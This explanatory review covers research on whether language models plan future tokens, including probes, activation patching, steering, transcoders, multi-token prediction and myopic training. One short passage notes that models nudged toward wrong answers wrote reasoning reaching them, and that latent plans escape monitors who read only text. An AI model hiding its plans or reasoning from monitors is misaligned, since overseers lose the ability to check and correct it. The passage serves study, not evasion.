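# Evidence that language models plan ahead for tokens they have not yet generated

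## What does it mean for a next-token predictor to plan ahead?

A large language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next small piece. The surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. This loop does not require the model to look more than one step ahead. Yet models write couplets that rhyme, and they put "an" rather than "a" before nouns they have not yet generated. Since 2023 researchers have been looking inside models to find out whether anything there prepares for these later words, or whether each word simply follows from the text so far.

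The one-step procedure does not settle the matter. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point to the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …) = ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

A good enough next-token predictor can therefore reproduce any distribution over texts, including one produced by an author who planned every line. Correct next-token probabilities depend on what might come later. The probability of "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" equals the summed probability of all continuations that begin with "an", and "an accountant" presumably makes up most of that sum. But a model could produce the same probability in more than one way. It might represent "accountant" first and use that to predict "an", or it might rely on a shallow association between the words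 of the prompt and "an".

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

These models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The splits can be odd. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020). The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state.

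A layer has two components, attention and a feed-forward network. Each computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The vector is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless some layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Reading in tokens and producing predictions mostly involve a small fraction of these dimensions, which leaves room for information unrelated to the next token.

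After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This happens at every position, not just at the end of the text, although chat interfaces don't show it.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention takes information from the residual stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another. The causal mask limits each position to information from itself and the positions before it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate how much depends on attention with a model that has no layers. This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

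A hidden state can influence later text in two ways. It can affect the token the model outputs at that position, which becomes part of the text, or later positions can use the state directly through attention. A plan that does not show in the words themselves can reach later positions only through attention.

### Why earlier states stay available

Because of the causal mask, adding text never changes the hidden states at earlier positions. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves this layer by layer. The input vector at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence, so later text doesn't affect it. Each layer then computes its result at a position from the previous layer's results at that position and earlier ones. If the added text didn't change those results, it doesn't change the new one either, so the same holds for every layer.

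Software uses this to save computation. It keeps a key-value cache, which stores the two vectors attention needs from each past token at every layer: a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on that token, and a value, which holds the information they receive. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes how the model then computes only the new token's key and value, while attention uses the stored ones for all earlier tokens.

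Suppose a model has just reached the end of the first line of a couplet and has computed there, somewhere in its residual stream, the sound on which the next line should end. Every position in the second line can use that information, but it stays there unchanged even if none does. The model cannot go back and revise it, so if the rhyme changes halfway through the line, the change has to come from states at later positions.

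### Teacher forcing and sampling

A model predicts next tokens under two quite different regimes, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that debates about planning keep mixing them up. During training, developers use existing text. At each position the model receives the true text up to that point, and training adjusts it to give the true next token a higher probability. For a prompt p and a response r, training maximises the average of

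Σᵢ log LM(rᵢ ; p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where every rᵢ comes from the existing text. The term for this, teacher forcing, goes back to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. When a model writes, by contrast, it samples a token and then gets that same token back as input. If it puts "a" where the training text had "an", it has to carry on from "a".

A familiar objection to next-token predictors is that errors accumulate during sampling. If a model makes a mistake at one token in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake within 200 tokens is above 86 percent. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that a model could have learned an excellent plan and still make mistakes in carrying it out. An outside program that checks and backtracks might correct those mistakes.

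Their own worry is that teacher forcing can reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns to look ahead. They built a small path-finding puzzle to show this. Several paths lead out from a central point, one of them ends at the goal, and the model must write down that path. Only the first step requires looking ahead. After that, the training text already shows which path is right, so the model can get each further step by looking up the one connection that leads onward. Transformers trained this way failed at the puzzle, although it is easy to solve by tracing the path backward from the goal.

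Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply this point to ordinary prose. A model that fails to predict "an" before "accountant" during training is given the "an" anyway, so its lack of foresight does it little harm. They suggest that training a model on its own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, may put more pressure on it to plan, but they did not test this. Teacher forcing need not remove all of that pressure, since training may still favour what Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, call pre-caching, which means computing information at one position for use at later ones.

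### Predicting a word, causing it, and leading up to it

Researchers have used the word "planning" for at least three separate claims, which need separate evidence. Suppose a model has finished the first line of a couplet and will end the second on "rabbit", as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the best-known example. The first claim is that "rabbit" can be predicted from the model's hidden state at the end of the first line. The second is that this state causes "rabbit", so altering it makes the second line end on a different word. The third is that the state also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to "rabbit" in a way that makes sense.

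Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of prediction without planning, in which a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. One could probably work out many of the later numbers from the model's hidden state at any point, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them because it only has to add two each time.

Their other case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would make the representation a cause of the later word. But the model can predict the intervening "is" after "The capital of Texas" without any information about which city is the capital. Unless the Austin representation also helps to produce "is", the model has not worked backward from the city to the words before it.

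Much of this work now relies on two pairs of definitions, which differ subtly. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating representations, at earlier positions, that encode properties of a later token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Only its definition of successful planning requires the representations to contribute causally to the later token, which it calls the goal token. That definition also requires the tokens in between to make the goal token more likely.

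Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally. For forward planning, a representation must cause the model to output a specific token or concept more than one step ahead. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to output a context that "licenses" the token, meaning one in which the token properly fits. They count a model as planning only if it meets both conditions. A hidden state that predicts the rhyme without causing it would therefore count as forward planning under Maar and colleagues' basic definition but not under Hanna and Ameisen's. The stricter definition seems preferable, because under the looser one the model that counts in twos would also be planning forward.

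In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) offer a rival definition, which requires an internal component that encodes the future token and causally influences it. They treat effects on the words in between as a consequence of planning.

The definitions above require less than planning in the everyday sense, which usually involves comparing several options and choosing one. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes between information about a possible future, the process that constructs that information, and the information's influence on what happens next. The definitions cover only the information and its influence, so a model could satisfy them with a single well-learned association from "financial records" to "accountant" to "an", without comparing any options.

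Researchers also study plans that never appear as text. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the model outputs the plan and implicit when the plan exists only in hidden activations. Hanna and Ameisen call the hidden kind latent. Explicit and implicit planning can occur together. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models then wrote out reasoning that arrived at it, which suggests that the answer was already influencing the models before the reasoning began. Hanna and Ameisen see latent planning partly as a safety question, because people who monitor a model by reading its text would not see a latent plan.

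### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict some property from a language model's hidden states, such as the word that will end the line. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information that predicts the property. But the probe, rather than the language model, may be working out the property from that information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much probes can learn on their own, using an older language model called ELMo. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a nonsense task in which every word had a randomly assigned label. A simple linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the nonsense task, while a small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The neural network's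 success on the real task reveals much less about ELMo, because the network can memorise even random labels.

The problem is worse for later tokens. A hidden state contains much information about the text so far, and that text is often enough to guess what comes next. A probe result should therefore be compared with how well the later token can be predicted from the text alone.

A probe may decode information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, since it never varied. Yet a probe recovered tense from one such model with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of that information came from the pretrained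 word vectors the models started with. These were pre-transformer sentence encoders, but in any architecture, information can be decodable without being used.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same gap in a test much closer to planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. From the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would introduce. In Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced the state at that token, at all layers at once, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the output switched to that other animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the animal usually did not change. The earlier positions still held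 the story's first sentence, so the model may have drawn the animal from there. The experiment does show that the state the probe used to predict the animal had little effect on which animal the model introduced.

A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, either. Sion tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about paths it did not choose in a simple symbolic world. In the most tightly controlled version, the decoder was right 52.1 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Sion interprets this as a limit of that decoder and test, not as evidence that the information is missing.

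### Patching and steering

Researchers have to change a hidden state to find out whether it affects the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a ladder of evidence in which a correlation between a hidden state and an output is not enough to show that changing the state would change the output.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its hidden states, then run it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one state with its saved counterpart. If the model becomes more likely to output "Paris", that state carries information about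 which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information is stored and affects the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies the method to planning and distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from "causally active planning sites", which only patching can establish.

Putting a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Replacing the original state with one from the run that lacks the behaviour tests whether the original was necessary. The answers can differ because models often have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the original component looked much less important than it was. Patching one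 place at a time can also miss effects that depend on several places together, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically. A patching result also holds only for the difference between the two prompts used, and for prompts like them.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed vector to a hidden state, which needs no second run while the model is writing. To push a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", Maar and colleagues take the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at only one token, at the end of the first line. In one of their examples, Google's Gemma2 9B first continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above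 bathed in a golden light", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it.

An effect like this is causal evidence that something at the end of the first line can control the second. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that a vector can change the answer without recreating any state the model would have computed by itself.

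### Features and transcoders

Individual numbers in a model's internal vectors seldom have a clear meaning of their own. Researchers have had more luck with features, directions in a model's internal activity that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as accountancy or the end of a line of verse. One way to find them is to train a transcoder. This auxiliary network imitates one of the model's feed-forward networks, but it has to do so by way of a very wide vector in which almost every entry is zero. With h for the input to the feed-forward network, it computes

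z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and from that the output W_dec z + b_dec

and each entry of z is one feature. In the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used, z has 163,840 entries at every layer. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the tokens that it makes more likely. A cross-layer transcoder, the costlier kind behind the "rabbit" findings, predicts contributions to the feed-forward outputs of all later layers as well.

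Researchers can calculate how strongly each feature active on an input contributes to the other features and to the final prediction. Hanna and Ameisen's diagram for the accountant sentence shows features for "accountant" feeding into features that promote "an". This kind of diagram, called a feature circuit, is more informative than a probe because it proposes a chain of causes that researchers can test by switching features off or turning them up. But it describes a simplified copy of the model. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed, so the diagram cannot show how a feature changes which positions the model draws on, and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears as an unexplained error term. Joshi and colleagues add that more than one set of features may reconstruct the model's activity well.

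Hanna and Ameisen report that the features for planned words appear to represent those words in general, whether or not the model is planning. An "accountant" feature that is active in the middle of a sentence about financial records could therefore reflect either the topic or an upcoming word, and researchers have to intervene on the feature to tell which.

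## Can a model's later tokens be read from one of its hidden states?

The hidden state a model uses to predict the next token, or its earlier version at a middle layer, might also reveal the token after that. Testing this is relevant only to the weakest of the three claims about planning, that something inside the model predicts a later word. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested it on GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model. They knew of no earlier work to compare their results with.

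### Four ways to read a hidden state

GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and Pal and colleagues ask whether that state alone is enough to recover "York" and "City" as well. They write h(T, l) for the hidden state at position T after layer l, and N for the number of tokens past the next one, so "New" is at N = 0, "York" at N = 1 and "City" at N = 2.

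Their simplest method is a linear map from the state to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. They train a separate map for every layer and distance. The map for N = 1 succeeds here if "York" gets the highest score.

Another linear map predicts a later hidden state instead of a token:

f(h(T, l)) ≈ h(T + N, L)

where L is the last layer. With N = 1, the target is the state that GPT-J will compute at "New", from which it predicts "York". GPT-J's own output step then turns the estimated state into a token, so the map does not have to learn the vocabulary.

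The remaining methods use GPT-J itself to read the hidden state, through activation patching. The researchers run the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the state at its last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. Nothing in the greeting suggests New York, so if the model continues with "New York City", the copied state must have carried that information.

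A transplant can also fail because the greeting doesn't bring out the information well. Pal and colleagues replaced the greeting with a learned prompt, which consists of ten vectors that take the place of word vectors but don't correspond to any words. They kept GPT-J frozen and adjusted the ten vectors to make the model's predictions after the transplant as close as possible to its predictions in the original text. They trained a separate prompt for each layer.

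The researchers took all their text from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection on which GPT-J was trained. They trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions and the learned prompts on 10,000 of these, then tested every method on another 1,000. At N = 1, the learned prompt matched GPT-J's token more than 48 percent of the time. A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of token pairs in 900,000 Pile documents, reached 20.1 percent. Combining the published figures for short and long tokens at layer 14 gives about 25 percent for each linear map and about 20 percent for the ordinary prompts, which did no better than the bigram baseline.

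The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, peaking at layer 14, while accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. So information about a later token, such as the "York" in "New York", seems easiest to extract about halfway through the model, before the later layers concentrate on "New".

Accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. When that confidence was below 30 percent, the learned prompt predicted the following token correctly 26 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 57 and then 77 percent in the middle groups, and to 95 percent when confidence was above 90 percent.

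### What the 48 percent includes

"New York City" is an easy case. GPT-J can hardly predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in" without some representation of New York, so the hidden state may contain information about "York" because it helps predict "New". "York" is also a very common token after "New". Many other correct predictions of later tokens could be similar, since the second half of a long word or stock phrase is often easy to predict from the first.

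Pal and colleagues tested part of this objection by measuring accuracy separately on names that span several tokens. It was 44 percent at N = 1, 42 percent at N = 2 and 37 percent at N = 3, similar to the overall results or slightly lower, so names don't explain the result. But the check doesn't cover split words, idioms or boilerplate, and a bigram baseline can't account for phrases longer than two tokens.

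The 48 percent figure is probably higher than it would be for text chosen at random, because the researchers sampled only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They did this to simplify the analysis, but such places are more common in predictable text, where the token after next is presumably easier to guess too.

The comparison between methods is also uneven, because the learned prompt gets an extra token. To test for "York", the researchers give the model the learned prompt with the transplanted state, then add the actual token "New" before reading the prediction. The linear maps have to predict "York" without "New". Some of the learned prompt's advantage may therefore come from the extra token and not from the hidden state. A more informative baseline than bigram counts would be the same learned prompt followed by "New", but with a state transplanted from unrelated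 text.

Even with that control, a successful transplant would not show that the inserted state already represents "York". A state inserted at layer 14 still passes through the other half of GPT-J, which may compute "York" from a more general representation of the place. The linear maps can do less of this computation, and they beat the bigram baseline at that layer by only about five percentage points. *Future Lens* gives good evidence that one state often contains enough information for GPT-J to produce the token after next, but much weaker evidence that the state represents that token in a form that can be read off directly.

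Researchers still use the method. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, for example, Kim and Lee (2026) applied it to three small models at the point where the models choose between "a" and "an". They found that the word after the article can be predicted from the hidden state at that point.

### How quickly the signal fades

Pal and colleagues studied GPT-J, a 2021 model, and only up to three tokens beyond the next. *Where's the Plan?* tests predictions further ahead in three much larger models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each model continued 1,200 passages from the Pile, producing its most probable token at every step. Linear probes trained on 1,000 of these continuations predicted later tokens in the other 200, and a prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. The baseline predictions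 were based on how common each token was, without using the hidden state.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, counting the next token as one, the probes did no better than the word-frequency baseline at any layer of any of the three models. The experiment served as a control for a study of couplets, in which a rhyme about eight tokens away was far easier to predict. The result suggests that, in ordinary text, words that far ahead can't routinely be predicted from hidden states.

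These results don't establish eight tokens as a hard limit, though. A linear probe from Llama's 8,192-dimensional state to its 128,256 tokens has more than a billion weights. If the training passages were about as long as the test passages, the probe had to learn these weights from roughly 100,000 positions, so it could easily have missed a faint signal. The results at shorter distances could instead overstate how much the state reveals about specific later tokens. Beating word frequency is not hard, because any state that reveals a passage's topic makes some words more likely than others.

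Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used a more flexible probe, a small nonlinear network that feeds into the model's own output step. They applied it to chains of thought on twelve tasks. They had trained one of their models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on these tasks to make its reasoning as settled and predictable as possible. In this model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, the first of which is the ordinary next token. Accuracy then generally declined up to the eighth token, the furthest they tested. It was much lower for Qwen3-32B, which they had not trained this way.

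The exceptions were tasks with a rigid format. In one, Parity, the model goes through a list of digits to work out whether a given digit appears an even or an odd number of times. Its reasoning repeats the same pattern for every digit, and the probe could predict further ahead. As with the model that counts in twos, this longer range is poor evidence of a plan. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models are myopic, with hidden states that mostly support the next local step.

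### How much does the text give away?

A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so they cannot contain any information about later tokens that the text lacks. At most, they make that information easier to extract. To show that they do, a probe has to outperform a good predictor given only the text, which is a much stronger baseline than word frequency.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes on four models' hidden states could predict upcoming events in stories better than predictors built on a separate model's representation of the text. The probes predicted the type of at least the next four events better than base rates would, but they clearly beat the other predictors only for the next event. If the same holds for tokens, some of the apparent look-ahead at longer distances reflects only how predictable the text is.

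Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, distrust probes, partly because a probe's error also depends on how complicated its target is. They measure mutual information instead, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

It is zero if A and B are independent. Hidden states have too many dimensions to estimate these probabilities directly, so the researchers trained an auxiliary network to compress all the states computed for a prompt into one of a limited number of codes. A second network did the same for the last-layer state that produced each later prediction. The researchers could then count how often each pair of codes occurred together.

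Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, where the next token depends mostly on nearby tokens. The information that the prompt's hidden states shared with later predictions fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. In another task, the models had to find a path through a network of numbered points, and the shared information stayed high along the path. In the shorter version of this task, the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model may be working backward from the goal.

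The method's values depend on how the networks compress the states, so the researchers use them only for comparisons within a task and do not treat them as a measure of planning. The method also uses all the states of the prompt together, so it doesn't show what any single state contains. Still, comparing the tasks shows that similar small models keep much more information about later steps when the task requires it.

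### Models that predict several tokens at once

Interest in later tokens also has a practical side, because a model that predicts several of them in one pass can write faster. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) describes a way to train for this. The model has a shared body and n separate output heads, each responsible for a different distance. Training minimises

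−Σₜ Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁ … xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

where ordinary training has only the term for i = 1. Hidden states in such a model have to be informative about later tokens, because training penalises the model when they are not. Success at predicting them is therefore no evidence that ordinary models look ahead.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared next-token training with multi-token training, which they expected to reduce short-sightedness, but found no consistent difference. In the grammar task, the shared information faded only slightly more slowly with multi-token training. On the longer paths, the multi-token model was right 85 percent of the time and the next-token model 60 percent, but on the shorter paths the next-token model was slightly ahead, with 92 percent against 88. So the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan found in next-token training doesn't extend to every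 path-finding task, and a model can retain information about later steps without being explicitly trained to predict them.

For models that already exist, one can calculate how predictable the token after next ought to be. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, do this by going through the possible next tokens y and adding up what the model would predict after each:

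P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁ … xₜ) = Σ_y P(xₜ₊₂ | x₁ … xₜ, y) · P(y | x₁ … xₜ)

In practice, the calculation includes only the tokens that make up 99 percent of the probability. The model processes each candidate y before predicting what follows, so the calculation requires no look-ahead in the hidden states. It is a demanding benchmark for any method that must predict the later token without those extra runs.

They compared it with new output heads, each a single transformer layer, attached to Pythia models, a family of open models in many sizes. The task was translation from German to English. The table shows how often the correct token after next was among the top five guesses. The last column gives the best result from several training recipes that also adjusted the body of the model.

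| Model size | Adding up over next tokens | Heads on frozen model | Heads and model trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 68% | 50% | 59% |
| 1 billion | 73% | 59% | 62% |
| 1.4 billion | 76% | 57% | 64% |
| 2.8 billion | 78% | 61% | 67% |

The frozen states are clearly informative, but the heads recover noticeably less than the model's own predictions imply. Mehra and colleagues think the later layers specialise in the next token and have probably discarded some of what the heads need. In the larger models, the middle layers already come close to the final next-token prediction. This fits the finding in *Future Lens* that the token after next is easiest to recover from middle layers.

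The first column also rises with model size, which can be explained without planning. Larger models spread their probability over fewer next tokens, so there are fewer possible continuations. If a probe finds more information about later tokens in a larger model, this may be part of the reason.

Other engineers have made ordinary models predict several tokens per pass by adding dummy tokens, called masks, to the end of the text and reading the predictions at their positions. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Knows the Future*, first tried something similar without training. They gave a model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by placeholders, and the right later tokens appeared among its 200 highest-scoring candidates, though this is one simple example with a generous cut-off. They then trained small additions to an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu3-8B, that were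 active only at eight mask positions and left its ordinary predictions unchanged. They counted a guess only if it matched what the model would have written one token at a time. The model averaged 1.9 tokens per step on a set of factual questions, 5.2 on school mathematics and 5.4 on a programming test, out of a possible nine.

Samragh and colleagues found that even the smallest additions they tried gave a reasonable gain, which they take as a sign that the model already had substantial knowledge of later tokens. They may be right, but *Future Lens* looked for a different kind of knowledge. A mask position can draw on the whole text at every layer and do new computation. Successful prediction from mask positions therefore shows that the model can work out later tokens when given extra positions, but leaves open whether any hidden state already held them.

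Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026) removed the need for training in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*. Their masks start as the average of the prompt's token vectors, and the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models stay frozen. With the largest number of guesses in the main comparison, the models produced between 1.6 and 1.7 tokens per pass. In a separate test with a single mask, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 1.73. Since one mask can add at most one token, the right token must have been among its 29 guesses in about 73 percent of passes. Three masks lowered the result to 1.57, partly because the guesses had to be divided among more positions.

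Goel and colleagues also tested methods that take their guesses from stored or repeated token sequences instead of masks. On the same Llama model, the best of these reached 1.64 tokens per pass, against 1.71 for the masks in the main comparison. On Qwen3-32B, the best reached 1.69, against 1.70 for the masks. On programming tasks, one of these methods beat the masks on Llama, with 2.27 tokens per pass, because code is so repetitive.

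## Why would training on the next token make a model prepare for later ones?

Each prediction is scored only against the next token, but training minimises the loss over a whole text, and every prediction after the first can use hidden states from earlier positions. Training can therefore favour computing something at one position that only later positions need. Wu, Morris and Levine show how this works in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* and estimate how much of this preparation happens in practice.

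### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

Training adjusts numbers in the model called weights. For each batch of text, the training software computes a loss, which is high if the model gave the true next tokens a low probability. It also computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

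Let ℓⱼ be the loss on the model's prediction at position j. For a text with n positions, training minimises

ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

A transformer uses the same weights θ at every position, but it helps to imagine a separate copy for each one, θ₁ to θₙ. The prediction at position j depends on θⱼ and also on the copies before it, because these produced the hidden states that position j reads through attention. It doesn't depend on any later copy, because of the causal mask. The gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for all the copies:

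∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j running from i to n

For a text with three positions, the sum has six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ |
| Weights at position 2 | none | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂ |
| Weights at position 3 | none | none | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

The terms on the diagonal adjust the computation at each position to reduce the loss at that position, while the three terms above the diagonal adjust earlier computations to reduce later losses. For example, if storing some information at position 1 would improve the prediction at position 3, the term ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ pushes the weights toward storing it.

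Wu and colleagues measured the combined size of the terms on the diagonal and of those above it in Pythia-410M at successive points in its training. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though a text of 64 tokens has only 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 above it. Training therefore seems to depend mostly on immediate predictions and less on later ones.

janus (2023) had already made this argument informally in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* and pointed out an important limit. A later loss can change what an earlier position stores, but it can't reward the model for choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict, because the training text is fixed.

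### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The terms above the diagonal make preparation possible, but they don't show that it happens. A later position might just use something that an earlier position computed for its own prediction, which Wu and colleagues call the breadcrumbs explanation. Under the alternative, pre-caching, the earlier position computes something because it will help later, even though it does not help predict the next token.

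It is often hard to tell whether a model computes something to prepare for later tokens or because it helps predict the next one. janus cites research showing that models retrieve facts about a subject, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, as soon as its name appears. The next token after "The Eiffel Tower" is probably "is", so retrieving the location looks like preparation for later tokens. But the text could also continue with "in Paris", where the location helps immediately, and the model could have learned to retrieve it for that reason alone.

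Wu and colleagues compare whole training runs. In myopic training, they remove every gradient term that carries a later token's loss back through an earlier position's hidden state. The model still reads earlier hidden states through attention, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants. A later loss can still adjust the weights that turn these states into keys and values, so the model can get better at retrieving what they contain, but the loss can't change the states themselves to make them more useful later.

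They also define what it means for the resulting weights to be myopic. Let ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) be the loss at position i when the weights θ̃ compute all the earlier positions and the weights θ compute the current one. The weights θ̃ are myopic if choosing θ = θ̃ minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

In other words, no other weights would make better immediate predictions given the past that the model has produced for itself. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds such weights under certain conditions, including a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Real neural networks don't meet that condition, so for them the method is an approximation.

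The myopia gap is the price of this restriction:

myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic model − lowest loss of any model

A gap near zero means that a model can do just as well without pre-caching. It doesn't mean that ordinary models do none, because a model could give up accuracy on the next token and gain about the same amount later. To check for this, Wu and colleagues define a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They take an ordinary trained model with weights θ* and let it supply all the past states, while another set of weights makes only the current prediction:

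local myopia bonus = maximum over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

No later position uses the states that θ produces, so θ can use all of its computation to predict the next token. If the ordinary model lost much next-token accuracy by preparing for later predictions, θ would predict the next token much more accurately than it does, and the bonus would be large.

### A task that cannot be solved well without preparation

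Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which breadcrumbs are no help. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch, which is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the right output is xₙ itself. If it is on, the right output is a sum over the ten previous numbers:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Suppose the sum covered only two previous numbers, 0.1 and 0.2. The right output would be sin 1 + sin 2, which is about 0.84 + 0.91 = 1.75. At the position where 0.1 came in, the right output was either 0.1 or a sum over numbers before it, so sin 1 was not needed there. A model that computes sin 1 at that position is therefore pre-caching.

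The models in this experiment had two layers, each with attention followed by a feed-forward network. A model that prepares can use its first layer to compute sin 1 and sin 2 at their own positions. Attention in the second layer then only has to combine the two results, which is easy because attention takes weighted averages.

A model that hasn't prepared has to collect the raw numbers and compute the sines afterwards. It can't average the numbers first, because 0.1 and 0.2 have the same average as 0 and 0.3, but the right output is 1.75 for the first pair and 0.14 for the second. With ten numbers, it would have to keep all ten separate and compute a complicated function of them in a single feed-forward network.

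The losses below measure the size of the errors, divided by p to make the rows comparable. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Myopic training did little better than outputting zero, and in the last row it did no better. In the first row, the switch is on only 1 percent of the time, so the model never needs a given sine in about 90 percent of cases (0.99¹⁰), but ordinary training still taught it to store them.

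Probes confirmed how the ordinary models did it. After the first layer, the state at each position contained the sine of that position's own number but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it also contained the earlier sines, and their sum lay along a single direction. The probes are unlikely to have computed the sines themselves, because they were linear and there is almost no linear relationship between x and sin(10x).

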